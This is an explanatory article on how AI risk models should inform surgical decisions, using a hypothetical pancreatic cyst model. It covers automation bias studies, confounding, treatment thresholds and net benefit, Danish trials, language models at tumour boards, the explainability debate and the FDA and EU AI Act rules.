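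In the trial, the doctor's diagnoses also appeared to influence the AI's. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's supposedly independent list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor went first, and 3% when the AI did. A surgeon who types "suspected cancer in a pancreatic cyst" into a language model before asking its opinion should not count agreement as a second opinion. A model that uses only register codes avoids this problem, unless the surgeon's suspicion has already been recorded as a code.

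### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement between these studies comes from differences in the tasks doctors were given. AI can hardly make doctors worse at a task they nearly always get wrong, as in the skin experiment, but it can when they start at 80% accuracy, as with the mammograms. The results also depend on the quality of the advice. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* reports that accuracy was highest when the advice was labelled as coming from an AI and came with a mark on the X-ray. All of the advice in that experiment was correct, so anything that made doctors follow it more would have looked like an improvement.

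In an earlier study that Haas and colleagues describe, radiologists who had heat maps were more accurate overall than those who didn't, but they overruled the AI less often when it was wrong.

Expert doctors can check an explanation against what they already know. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, doctors made their own diagnosis from an image of the eardrum and then saw the AI's. When the two differed, professors switched to the AI's answer 66% of the time, compared with 80% for junior residents and 84% for senior ones. Across 1,300 assessments, doctors corrected 384 errors after seeing the AI's diagnosis and changed 46 correct answers to wrong ones. This was a net improvement, but the AI was right in the great majority of the disagreements. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when the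 AI's suggestion was correct and 40% when it wasn't.

The form of a written explanation also matters. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues collected 2,020 assessments from radiologists who received a language model's advice in different formats (*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*). Step-by-step reasoning gave the best results, as *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* reports, and helped the radiologists judge when to rely on the model. A list of possible diagnoses made them more likely to follow a wrong suggestion, although doctors use such lists every day.

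This doesn't necessarily contradict the skin experiment, where written reasons helped doctors the least, because the readers and the explanations were different. The radiologists were specialists working in their own field, and a chain of steps gave them several separate claims to compare with the image. The primary care doctors received a short justification of another model's answer, for conditions that most of them couldn't identify. A step that a reader can check is useful even if it doesn't accurately describe the model's calculation, because the reader is testing the claim itself. For the cyst, the surgeon could check "the duct is wider than normal" by measuring the duct on the scan, but would have no similar way to check "the patient's history resembles that of patients with cancer".

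Committing to a diagnosis first probably helps most when the doctor has good grounds for it. That might explain why the order made so little difference to final accuracy in the skin experiment, where most first answers were wrong.

### What these experiments leave untested about surgery

Most of these experiments tested diagnosis, where the researchers could mark each answer as right or wrong. None tested a surgeon's decision about whether to operate. The decision to resect can't be marked in the same way, because a pathologist can establish whether the cyst contained cancer, but nobody can observe how the same patient would have fared without the operation.

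The thyroid review describes a test that comes somewhat closer to surgery, in which 20 operators each scanned the same five patients and recommended whether to take a biopsy. Their recommendations were correct 69.8% of the time before they used the AI and 69.2% afterwards. The AI's accuracy ranged from 40% to 100% depending on who did the scan. Five patients are too few for a general conclusion, but the range suggests that results can change a lot when doctors have to collect the data themselves, an effect that experiments with ready-made images would not detect.

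Doctors' wrong answers in the online experiments also harmed nobody, whereas a surgeon who removes part of a healthy pancreas can't undo it. Surgeons may therefore be more sceptical of an AI than the participants were, or they may be less sceptical because ignoring a score of 0.92 and missing a cancer would be hard to justify. Surgeons also have time to repeat the scan or discuss the patient with colleagues, and either could expose a bad recommendation before it does any harm.

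How often the advice is wrong also matters. The AI in the skin experiments was right about 80% of the time, and the trials with planted errors gave misleading advice in half of the cases. At the cyst clinic, only about one in six patients with a score of 0.92 has cancer. If surgeons there deferred to high scores as readily as the public deferred to GPT-4V's reasons, most of the resulting operations would remove cysts without cancer, even though the model is right about most of the clinic's patients.

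These short experiments also did not show what happens over years of use, when doctors learn from the results of their decisions. Learning from a resection is difficult because the model can look right whether or not the pathologist finds cancer. If there is none, the surgeon can still believe that the cyst would have become malignant.

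## From a predicted risk to a decision to operate

Even if 17% is exactly right, it is only the probability of cancer, and the surgeon also needs to know how much an operation would change the patient's outcome.

### The outcome that nobody observes

The effect of an operation is the difference between two outcomes for the same patient:

effect of surgery = P(good outcome with surgery) − P(good outcome without surgery)

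A register records only one of these outcomes for each person, so a model trained on it can predict the outcomes that occurred very accurately and still give no information about the ones that did not.

*Prediction of 30-day, 90-day, and 1-year mortality after colorectal cancer surgery* used records of 57,521 patients from four Danish national databases to model deaths after bowel cancer surgery. The AUC for death within a year was 0.86, and the average prediction agreed closely with the 12.8% of patients who died. But all of these patients had surgery, so the model doesn't estimate how long someone would live without it. Untreated bowel cancer is usually fatal, so a patient with a 40% predicted risk of dying within a year of the operation may still live longer by having it, and the surgeon can't tell from the prediction alone.

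A high risk does not imply a large benefit either. Two invented patients with the same kind of tumour make the point.

| | Risk of dying within five years without surgery | With surgery | Gain from surgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient with severe heart failure | 70% | 72% | −2 points |
| Otherwise healthy patient | 30% | 15% | +15 points |

A model that ranked these patients by risk would put the first at the top of the operating list, although only the second would benefit from surgery.

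Risk is a better guide when a treatment works about equally well for everyone and does little harm. If an exercise programme prevented 30% of complications in all patients, it would lower a 50% risk by 15 percentage points and a 10% risk by only 3, so it would make sense to start with high-risk patients. Major surgery is seldom like this, because age and illness make the operation more dangerous as well as the disease.

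### Confounding by indication

Comparing patients who had the operation with patients who didn't would not solve the problem, even in a very large register, because surgeons choose whom to operate on for reasons that also affect the outcome. Epidemiologists call this confounding by indication.

In the invented figures below, surgeons operate on most cysts with a solid lump in the wall and few others. The operation lowers the five-year risk of death from 50% to 30% for patients with a lump and raises it from 3% to 5% for patients without one.

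| | Had surgery | Died | No surgery | Died |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solid lump | 800 | 240 (30%) | 200 | 100 (50%) |
| No lump | 100 | 5 (5%) | 900 | 27 (3%) |
| All patients | 900 | 245 (27%) | 1,100 | 127 (12%) |

In the bottom row, surgery appears to more than double the risk of death because most of the surgical patients had the dangerous kind of cyst. Comparing surgical with non-surgical patients separately for those with and without a lump gives the right answer, but a model trained on diagnosis codes cannot make that comparison.

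The bias can also go the other way. If surgeons turn down frail patients, the people who did not have surgery will die sooner for reasons unrelated to the cyst, and the operation will look better than it is. Both kinds of selection happen at once, and nobody can tell from the codes which is stronger. Statistical adjustment removes only recorded differences. A randomised trial avoids the problem because it assigns treatment by chance, so the groups differ only by luck.

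### Predictions that help to bring about the outcome

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows mathematically that acting on a model's predictions can harm patients while its AUC stays good.

Suppose a model predicts the risk of death within two years for patients with pancreatic cancer, all of whom currently have surgery. It correctly gives 100 frail patients a risk of 60% and 100 fitter patients a risk of 30%. The hospital decides that surgery is wasted on people with a 60% risk of dying and stops offering it to the frail patients, but without surgery their risk rises to 90%.

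| | All patients have surgery | Frail patients no longer have surgery |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths among 100 frail patients | 60 | 90 |
| Deaths among 100 fitter patients | 30 | 30 |
| AUC of the model | 0.65 | 0.81 |

The new policy causes 30 deaths, and the AUC goes up. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would see that the model had become better at identifying patients who die, and might conclude that it was right not to operate on them.

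A calibration check would show that something had changed, because the model predicted that 60% would die and 90% did. But if the developers then retrain the model on the new records, it will predict 90%, match the outcomes and make surgery look even more pointless. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also point out that a model that is well calibrated both before and after a hospital adopts it cannot have changed how patients with a given score fare, which would be a failure for a tool meant to improve outcomes.

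A useful model can look worse after deployment. If a high score leads doctors to prevent the outcome, the patients with high scores stay well and the predictions look like false alarms.

For pancreatic cysts, the effect could arise through the cancer register. Surgeons who follow the model send pathologists more tissue from patients with high scores. Pathologists would then find some small cancers that would otherwise have gone unnoticed for years, and these would count in favour of the model, while similar cancers in patients with low scores would remain unrecorded. If the label was the operation itself, each resection that follows the model's advice confirms the prediction, because it is recorded as another case in which surgeons chose resection.

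### The treatment threshold

If the surgeon has a trustworthy probability of cancer and some estimate of what the operation does, the two can be combined. Let B be what a patient with cancer gains from surgery, and H what a patient without cancer loses by it, both on the same scale, such as years of healthy life. With a probability of cancer p, the average result of operating is

expected gain = p × B − (1 − p) × H

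This is above zero when p × B is larger than (1 − p) × H. Solving for p gives the treatment threshold, the probability above which treating is expected to do more good than harm:

treatment threshold = H / (H + B)

Suppose the benefit of operating on a cancer is three times the harm of operating on a harmless cyst. The threshold for operating is then 1 / (1 + 3), or 25%. If the benefit and harm are equal, the threshold is 50%. The table applies both thresholds to the 64-year-old's two possible risks: 45% if the surgeon corrects only for how common cancer is in the clinic, and 17% if the referral code also needs correcting.

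| | Threshold | Expected gain at 45% | Expected gain at 17% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer gains 3, harmless cyst loses 1 | 25% | +0.80 | −0.32 |
| Cancer gains 1, harmless cyst loses 1 | 50% | −0.10 | −0.66 |

Only one of the four combinations favours surgery. A 17% risk is too low to justify operating under either assumption about gain and loss, and so is the 22% risk the patient would have if the clinic's true cancer rate were 4%. Resolving the dispute over the referral code would therefore settle the decision if the gain is three times the loss, but would make no difference if the two are equal.

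### What pancreatic surgery costs

The size of H depends largely on the hospital. *In-hospital Mortality Following Pancreatic Surgery in Germany Is Higher Than Anticipated* (Nimptsch, Krautz and colleagues, 2016) used nationwide hospital data from 2009 to 2013 and found that about 10% of patients died in hospital after major pancreatic surgery. Specialist centres commonly report 1% to 3%. The German figure is old and includes many patients with advanced cancer, so it probably overstates the danger for someone whose cyst was found by chance. Still, it shows that a famous centre's results may not apply elsewhere.

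Most patients survive, but they often have complications. LEOPARD, a Dutch trial published in 2019, compared keyhole with open surgery in 108 patients who had the left part of the pancreas removed. Severe complications, those needing at least one further procedure, affected 25% of patients after keyhole surgery and 38% after open surgery. A common complication is a fistula, a leak of pancreatic juice that can damage nearby tissue. Losing part of the pancreas can also cause diabetes or make it worse.

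The threshold can move a lot even when deaths are the only harm counted. Suppose that removing a cancer now rather than leaving it raises the chance of being alive in five years by 20 percentage points (an invented figure), before counting deaths from the operation. H is then just the risk of dying from the operation. Patients with cancer run that risk too, so it must also be subtracted from their gain.

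| Deaths from the operation | Gain if the cyst is cancer (B) | Loss if it is harmless (H) | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18 points | 2 points | 10% |
| 5% | 15 points | 5 points | 25% |
| 10% | 10 points | 10 points | 50% |

By this count, a risk of 17% would justify surgery at a hospital where 2% of patients die from the operation, but not at one where 5% do. Counting fistulas and diabetes as well as deaths raises every threshold in the table. But some cysts that are harmless for the three years the model covers would become malignant later, so removing them can still benefit the patient.

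The threshold depends just as much on the alternative to surgery. If surgeons didn't operate on the 64-year-old, most would keep watching the cyst, for example by repeating the scan in six months. B is the gain from operating now compared with watching. If regular scans would catch enough cancers in time to halve B from 20 points to 10, all three thresholds would double. The best hospital's threshold would be 20%, so a 17% probability of cancer would no longer justify operating immediately even there. At the hospital with 10% mortality, no probability of cancer would.

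The formula also treats all cancers alike. B is large for an early cancer that surgery can cure, but near zero or negative for one that has already spread. A model that mainly recognised advanced cancers would give high scores to the people surgery helps least.

### Net benefit

The threshold applies to one patient. To judge whether a model is worth using for a whole clinic, statisticians add up the gains and losses of everyone who would have an operation because of it. Each correct flag gains B and each false alarm loses H. Dividing the total by B and by the number of patients, n, gives the net benefit:

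net benefit = true positives / n − (false positives / n) × t / (1 − t)

Here t is the treatment threshold, and t / (1 − t) equals H / B. At a threshold of 25%, this ratio is one third, so the harm of three unnecessary operations cancels out the benefit of one useful one. The comparison below uses the developers' 90% sensitivity and specificity and 1,000 patients in each setting. Each figure is the net benefit multiplied by 1,000, so one unit equals the benefit of correctly removing one cancer.

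| Policy | Surgical records (300 cancers) | Clinic for incidental cysts (30 cancers) |
|---|---|---|
| Operate on nobody | 0 | 0 |
| Operate on everybody | +67 | −293 |
| Operate on flagged patients | +247 | −5 |

In the surgical records, the model is far better than either simple policy. In the clinic, it finds 27 of the 30 cancers but does slightly more harm than good, because 97 patients would lose part of a healthy pancreas. The table makes the model look better than it is, because it omits the extra false alarms from the referral code.

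The model could still be useful if the hospital operated only at higher scores. If the clinic differed from the surgical records only in how common cancer is, operating only on patients in the two highest of the ten score groups would remove about 19 cancers and 15 harmless cysts, for a net benefit of about 14. With the referral code in every record, a 25% risk corresponds to a score of about 0.95, so the hospital would have to set its threshold there, just above the 64-year-old's score of 0.92.

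Net benefit includes an explicit judgement of how bad an unnecessary operation is, which the AUC leaves out. Because people disagree about that judgement, researchers usually plot net benefit over a range of thresholds, called a decision curve. Many studies report only the AUC. Nikitaras, Tsoti and Pramateftakis (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in colorectal cancer multidisciplinary decision-making*, make this criticism of a web-based tool that predicts whether bowel cancer will return, with an AUC of about 0.83. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and computational prediction models for risk stratification, treatment response*, want developers to set the threshold for action before a model is used.

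But calculating net benefit still requires estimates of B and H from another source. If surgery doesn't help the patients whose cancers a model finds, the calculation will still count finding those cancers as a benefit.

### A Danish model in use

Few models built on national registers have reached patients awaiting surgery. Rosen, Ose and colleagues (2025) described one in *Clinical implementation of an AI-based prediction model for decision support*. According to Nikitaras and colleagues, the team developed it with registry data on 18,403 patients who had bowel cancer surgery, tested it on another 806, and then used it in the care of 194.

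The model estimates a patient's risk of dying within a year of the operation. Doctors at Zealand University Hospital used that estimate to place each patient in one of four groups. Each group had its own package of care around the operation, with more intensive care for groups at higher risk. The packages included physical training and better nutrition. The decision to operate came beforehand and did not depend on the model.

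| | Standard care | Care guided by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Severe complications | 28.0% | 19.1% |
| Medical complications | 37.3% | 23.7% |

Liu and colleagues define a severe course as a score above 20 on the comprehensive complication index, which combines all of a patient's complications, weighted by severity, into a number from 0 to 100. The differences are large, at about one fewer severe course for every 11 patients and one fewer patient with medical complications for every seven. With 194 patients, the true rate of severe complications under the new system could be anywhere from about 14% to 25%, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole improvement.

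In the University of Copenhagen's *Cancer patients experience fewer complications with help from artificial intelligence*, Ismail Gögenur, the surgeon behind the project, credited the AI tool with reducing complications and readmissions. The study can't support that claim, because the hospital introduced the model and the packages of care together, and the study compared patients treated before and after that change. Exercise, nutrition and closer follow-up might have produced the same improvement if surgeons had assigned them by judgement or given them to everyone. Surgical technique, the patients' health or other factors may also have changed between the two periods. Nikitaras and colleagues likewise conclude that the design could not separate the effect of the tool from that of the packages.

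The university also reported that the reduction seemed greatest among the most seriously ill. One would expect this if the packages prevented a similar share of complications in every group, and it gives some support to assigning the packages by risk. The result is not evidence that the model identified high-risk patients better than a surgeon would have.

### Separating the model from the care

The Danish researchers have since designed a trial that separates the two. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *The AIDPRO-CRC Trial* describes a randomised comparison of 1,200 patients at seven Danish hospitals who are due to have potentially curative surgery for bowel cancer. For half, a surgeon assesses the risk with the model's help, and for the other half an experienced surgeon does so without it. Patients in both groups then receive one of the same four packages, from A for low risk to D for very high risk,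 so any difference in results should come from how the hospital sorted the patients.

The researchers chose 600 patients per group to have a 93% chance of detecting a saving of $94.90 per patient, assuming that unaided surgeons put too many people in the high-risk groups. The university's article about the earlier study mentioned a possible saving of 18,000 Danish kroner per patient, or roughly $2,700, which is almost thirty times larger. The two calculations may include different costs, but the difference suggests that most of the earlier saving came from the packages, which both groups in the trial receive.

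The main hypothesis is that the model makes care cheaper without making patients worse off. That would be an achievement, and an exception to the rule that a model is useless if outcomes stay the same. But it will be hard to show that patients are no worse off. If about a fifth of patients have severe complications, a trial of this size can reliably detect only differences of about 6 percentage points or more, so it could easily miss an increase of 2 or 3 points.

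A smaller study alongside the trial will test whether doctors agree with each other more when they use the platform. About 30 doctors will recommend treatment for a total of 75 written cases. Agreement is useful to measure, but doctors who all follow the same wrong prediction will also agree.

According to MedPath, the researchers will learn which group is which only after finishing the analyses and writing two abstracts, one for each possible winner. This is meant to keep them from reading the results in the model's favour. ClinicalTrials.Veeva listed the trial as enrolling in February 2026, and it does not appear to have reported results.

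Doctors decide who is eligible for curative surgery, and who receives chemotherapy or radiotherapy, before the trial assigns anyone to a group, so the model does not affect those decisions. This limits the harm an error can do. If the model wrongly rates a patient as high risk, the operation may be postponed by two to four weeks for training, better nutrition and treatment of anaemia. If it wrongly rates a patient as low risk, the patient has the standard operation sooner. H in the treatment threshold is small, so even a modest probability of complications can justify the extra care. The same reasoning would not work for the cyst model, because H is much larger for a resection.

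Experience with AI in endoscopy, where doctors look inside the gut with a camera, is a reason to wait for the trial's results. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, describe a single-centre trial in which AI cut the miss rate for stomach tumours and precancerous growths from 27.3% to 6.1%. A later trial with 29,514 people at 24 hospitals found no significant improvement in the detection rate for such growths, which was 1.42% with AI and 1.25% without. In colonoscopy, a pooled analysis of 28 randomised trials showed that AI helped doctors find more adenomas, growths that can become cancer, but also led them to remove more tissue that turned out not to be an adenoma.

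### AI at the tumour board

In many hospitals, a tumour board rather than a single surgeon would discuss the 64-year-old's case. At this regular meeting, surgeons, oncologists, radiologists and pathologists agree on a treatment for each patient. Researchers have begun to use language models in these meetings, and this use is closer to the decision to operate than the one in the Danish trial.

Nikitaras and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Perez and colleagues of live board meetings covering many types of cancer. The model's input led the board to refine 10.3% of its final recommendations and replace 3.4%, leaving about 86% unchanged. These percentages do not show whether the changes improved the recommendations.

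Two other studies give examples of such changes. In *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations*, a board made its decisions on 17 patients and then looked at the suggestions of two language models. It considered one recommendation substantially improved, because a model had flagged a follow-up examination that nobody had done yet. In *AI-enhanced oncology MDT 2.0*, a board reviewed the cases where it had disagreed with an AI and changed its mind in about half of them, or 15% of all cases. All of those changes concerned further treatment after surgery for stage II colon cancer, so none was about whether to operate.

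More often, researchers measure how frequently a language model agrees with what a board has already decided. In the largest study that Nikitaras and colleagues review, with 1,423 bowel cancer cases, three models agreed with the board 62.5% to 65.4% of the time. Agreement is a poor measure of correctness, because boards make mistakes and hospitals' practices differ. But disagreement doesn't usually seem to mean the AI has found an error. In a study of 100 patients, the board's plan followed the German guideline in 94.1% of cases where ChatGPT-4 substantially disagreed with it before treatment.

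No trial has yet settled whether patients do better when a board uses these tools. Clinical Trials Finder's *Large Language Models Assist in Tumor MDT* lists as recruiting a randomised trial sponsored by Sun Yat-sen Memorial Hospital in China. The planned enrolment is 60 participants, which is too few to show a difference in survival unless that difference is very large.

In 30 patients whose bowel cancer had spread to the liver, a language model agreed with the board in 66.7% of cases. When the researchers also told the model whether the tumours could potentially be removed, agreement rose to 93.3%. Much of what surgeons at a board meeting have to work out, usually from the scans, is whether a tumour can be removed, so the model reached the higher figure with their answer already supplied.

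## What a surgeon needs before acting on an unexplained recommendation

Even if the developers of the cyst model disclose the label, the test results and the right correction for the clinic's patients, the surgeon still won't know why the model recommended a resection with a score of 0.92. Doctors, philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether the missing explanation should stop anyone from acting on the recommendation. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) reviewed 34 publications on this question and found neither a consensus nor a trend towards one.

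### Why a doctor might need reasons

An explanation of a model's recommendation could help a doctor catch a mistake. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) describes the worry that clinicians who can't follow a model's reasoning can't tell whether bias or a spurious correlation has distorted its output. If the screen had listed the referral code as the main input behind the 0.92 score, the surgeon would have had grounds to discount it.

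Doctors often miss such clues, as most did in the respiratory failure experiment when heat maps exposed the biased models. A hospital can also find a model's shortcuts by testing it. There is therefore a stronger case for giving a model's reasons to the people who test it than for printing them beside each patient's score.

Testing does less to settle a disagreement about one patient. If a colleague thinks the cyst is dangerous and the surgeon doesn't, they can compare their reasons, but a score alone comes with no reasons. Blackman and Veerapen reply that a doctor consults a model alongside everything else and can overrule it. That is true, but it doesn't settle how much the score should change the surgeon's opinion. A calibrated probability helps, but the surgeon also has to know which inputs the model used, because a score that already reflects the radiologist's report shouldn't count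 as evidence independent of the scan. Any developer can supply a list of inputs, which is much less than a full explanation.

Patients may want reasons too. According to *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2025), medicine involves relations between people as well as cures, and an opaque model deprives patients of answers about their treatment. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Singh, Dangi and Pokharel (2026) describe a neurosurgeon who advises against operating on an aneurysm, a bulge in a blood vessel. The surgeon can cite the patient's age, the aneurysm's position and the operation's dangers, and the family can question each point. Singh and colleagues think opacity matters more in neurosurgery than in most fields because the harm can be permanent. According to *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, poor transparency is also a major contributor to disputes between patients and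 doctors over whether further treatment is pointless.

A surgeon can have a reason to operate without knowing what caused the problem. For example, a surgeon who can't say why a cyst formed can still say why removing it might help. "Resection recommended" gives no such reason, so the surgeon would have to supply one from the scan. The usual reply is that consent has never required anyone to understand a mechanism. Blackman and Veerapen cite estimates that as many as two in three patients have a symptom for which doctors can offer no biological cause, and doctors treat them anyway. But those estimates concern the causes of symptoms, which are different from the reasons for an operation.

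### Readable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks developers seldom have to choose between accuracy and a model whose reasoning people can follow. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she argues for models that people can understand from the start, rather than black boxes, whose workings people can't follow. In IAPA's *Stop Gambling with Black Box and Explainable Models on High-Stakes Decisions*, she says she would like people to use a black box for a high-stakes decision only when no understandable model is equally accurate.

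Part of Rudin's evidence comes from a contest to predict which of about 10,000 loan applicants would repay. In *What assumptions do we make when using black box predictive models?*, she reports that her team's readable model was right 73.8% of the time and had an AUC of 0.806, while the best black boxes reached 73% and 0.80. But the loan data had only 23 columns and was far simpler than decades of dated diagnoses. Black boxes can also be meaningfully more accurate, as the neural networks were in the pneumonia project of the 1990s.

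Blackman and Veerapen object that the best readable model can never beat the best model overall, because readable models are a subset of all possible models. This is correct, but the two may be equally accurate, and developers never know which model will be best for future patients. If the readable model is less accurate, insisting on it could lead to deaths, but so could insisting on accuracy, because a more accurate model helps patients only if doctors respond well to its output. *Data over dialogue* (Hatherley, 2025) suggests that preferring a highly accurate black box to a less accurate but readable model may itself be a "lethal prejudice". The surgeon can't tell from general arguments which choice is better for pancreatic cysts, but can ask the developers whether they tried a readable model and how well it performed.

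### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

The philosopher Alex John London made the best-known case against requiring explanations from medical AI in 2019. *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* quotes his point that doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it works, and still don't know for certain why lithium stabilises mood. If trials can justify prescribing those drugs, they could also justify using an unexplained model.

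London also warns that a satisfying theory can mislead. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to smaller operations because they believed that removing as much of the breast as possible would make cancer less likely to return. They could all have explained this clearly to their patients, but clinical trials eventually showed that they were wrong.

The comparison with drugs has a weakness, because a model's performance can change from one hospital to another while a tablet stays the same. Blackman and Veerapen cite a model for diabetic eye disease that outperformed specialists during development but could not grade many images from a hospital in Thailand, where the lighting was poor. They answer that explanations wouldn't prevent this, and that a doctor can compare a patient with the people in the training data, as one would for a drug trial. That seems right, provided the developers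 disclose who those people were. Because performance varies, a model also has to be shown to work in more places than a drug does. The cyst model has not had the kind of trial that justified lithium, at the clinic or anywhere else.

Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma took a similar position in 2021. They argued that if testing and past use show a model to be reliable, we can be justified in believing its output even if nobody can follow the calculation. But they did not think this was enough to justify acting on the output, because someone still has to work out what is best for the patient. The surgeon could accept a risk of 17% as accurate and still be right not to operate.

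Some doctors already rely on unexplained outputs. In *Building a house without foundations?*, an interview study of intensive care in 24 countries, one doctor said that anaesthetists use monitors with patented algorithms and "just get a number". Another said they would be comfortable with an unexplained system if there was evidence that it worked. But a skilled anaesthetist, unlike the surgeon, can also look at the patient's raw brain waves and form a separate opinion.

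Blackman and Veerapen prefer to compare the AI's recommendations with clinical guidelines. About half of the recommendations in those guidelines rest on expert opinion alone, and doctors follow them without treating them as orders. However, a doctor who doubts a guideline can read the committee's arguments or ask its members, which isn't possible with the AI's confidence score of 0.92.

Explanations can also give false reassurance. Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues argued in 2021 that current methods can't reliably explain decisions about individual patients, and that thorough validation would protect patients better. Other critics, quoted by HealthExec, say these methods produce "ersatz understanding", a false impression of knowing how the model works, and that changing a few pixels can change the explanation. Rudin agrees that explaining a black box gives it undeserved authority, but concludes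 that developers should stop building black boxes. A rule that only required an explanation with every output would satisfy neither Rudin nor the other critics, because a language model could write one for any score.

### Hinton's question

In February 2020, Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist whose research underlies modern neural networks, asked Twitter users to imagine having cancer and choosing between a human surgeon with an 80% cure rate and an AI surgeon that has a 90% cure rate but can't explain how it works. He asked whether they would want the AI surgeon to be illegal. Hinton has also pointed out that people recognise a handwritten number without being able to say how, according to the University of Toronto's *A recipe to save lives*.

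If the two rates are a fair comparison, banning the AI would leave ten more patients in every hundred uncured, which is a serious harm to accept for the sake of an explanation. But the same rates could arise even if the human surgeon had a higher cure rate for every kind of patient, as in these invented figures.

| | Cured by the AI surgeon | Cured by the human surgeon |
|---|---|---|
| Early cancer | 837 of 900 (93%) | 475 of 500 (95%) |
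| Advanced cancer | 63 of 100 (63%) | 325 of 500 (65%) |
| All patients | 900 of 1,000 (90%) | 800 of 1,000 (80%) |

The AI's overall rate is higher only because it operates on fewer people with advanced cancer. A randomised trial would avoid this imbalance, so Hinton's question assumes that someone has run one or made the groups comparable another way. It also assumes that the trial's patients resemble the person choosing and that researchers followed them long enough to know who was cured.

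Hinton's patient definitely has cancer, whereas the 64-year-old may not. Suppose surgeons operate on 1,000 people with cysts, 170 of whom have cancer, and nobody dies from the operation. If the 830 without cancer counted as cured, the cure rate would be 83% even if surgery cured none of the cancers. A model that recommended surgery freely could score very well on this measure. Hinton's question is a good challenge to anyone who would reject a proven system because it gives no reasons, but nobody has measured what happens to patients who follow the cyst model's advice.

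### What the FDA recommends

American law does not count decision-support software as a medical device if it meets four criteria. One is that a health professional can independently review the basis of the software's recommendations and need not rely primarily on them. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, explains how it interprets the criteria in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). It issued the document on 6 January and replaced it with a slightly corrected version on 29 January. The FDA recommends four kinds of information for the independent review.

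| What the FDA recommends providing | What that would mean for the cyst model |
|---|---|
| The purpose of the software, its intended users and its intended patients | Whether it is for cysts found by chance or only for patients already referred for surgery |
| The inputs, how to obtain them, why they matter and how good the data must be | The codes it uses, including the referral code |
| A plain-language account of how the developers built and tested it, including the data and study results | The label, the registers, and the fact that 30% of the test patients had cancer |
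| Relevant facts about the individual patient, including missing or unexpected data | Which codes influenced this 0.92, and a warning that the model never had the scan |

The surgeon's screen shows none of this information. The list is more modest than many demands for explainable AI, because most of it describes the model in general, and a developer could supply the part about the individual patient without showing every step of the calculation.

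Software for urgent decisions, such as a sepsis alarm (one of the FDA's examples), doesn't meet the criterion however much information it provides, because the FDA thinks a professional is unlikely to have time to review it. The FDA is also concerned that automation bias increases under time pressure. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* criticises the agency for supporting this with a single paper from 2004, although newer experiments with deliberately wrong advice suggest that automation bias is a problem even without a deadline. Software that analyses medical images remains a device under a separate criterion, whether or not it gives reasons. That criterion doesn't cover the cyst model, which uses only codes, but it would cover a version that measured the cyst on the CT scan.

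In its 2022 guidance, the FDA expected exempt software to offer a list of options. It now says it won't enforce device requirements against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The law firm Covington notes that the FDA doesn't define "clinically appropriate". For a cyst found by chance, both surgery and regular scans may be appropriate, so "resection recommended" would probably not qualify.

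Two of the FDA's examples involve surgery. In the first, software that uses a patient's history, symptoms and documented findings to recommend either conservative treatment for chronic low back pain or referral to a spine surgeon is not a device. The same software is a device when used for acute back pain after an injury, because the patient may need immediate treatment. In the second, software that estimates the risk of death and complications 90 days and one year after a lung transplant, to help with planning and discussions between doctor and patient, is not a device. It becomes one if it incorporates medical images or genomic data, or if it predicts death during the operation or hospital stay from near real-time measurements to guide immediate care. The software does not decide that someone should have an operation in either of the non-device examples.

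The closest example to the cyst model is a model that recommends follow-up after a mammogram. Although its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites, the FDA would still treat it as a device because the doctor can't see exactly which information it uses, whether the training and test data were independent, or which variables influenced the recommendation.

If software counts as a device, the FDA oversees it and may have to clear or approve it before sale. A model that shows its basis can therefore reach hospitals without any FDA review of its accuracy, while one that gives no reasons may need a review. The FDA says its guidance is meant to clarify which software falls outside the device definition. The guidance is not binding, and as Wireless Life Sciences' *FDA CDS Guidance* (2026) notes, it does not regulate clinical practice. A surgeon can't use it to decide whether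 to operate, but its four kinds of information are sensible things to ask a developer for.

### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act regulates how hospitals use certain models as well as how companies sell them. Its main duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include AI that needs an outside assessment before sale and is either a product covered by listed EU product laws or a safety component of one. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the May 2026 political agreement on amendments to the Act, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, settled that AI medical devices belong in this category. Unlike machinery, they received no exemption, so both the AI Act and the EU's medical device law will probably apply to them, according to Mondaq.

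Article 13 of the Act requires developers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for users to interpret its output. The instructions must state the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks, and describe any ability it has to explain its output. Under Article 14, the people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias and override its output. Neither article requires each recommendation to come with a reason.

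Article 86 gives a person significantly affected by a decision the right to have the organisation that made it explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. But this right applies only to the systems listed in the Act's Annex III, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring or the triage of emergency patients. A model that recommends a resection would be high-risk as a medical device under Annex I, so the 64-year-old could not rely on Article 86.

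The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports. It moved the deadline for high-risk AI in products such as medical devices from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The deadline for stand-alone systems such as hiring software moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation. The developers of a cyst model therefore don't have to comply with Articles 13 and 14 yet, but a hospital can ask for the same information in its contract.

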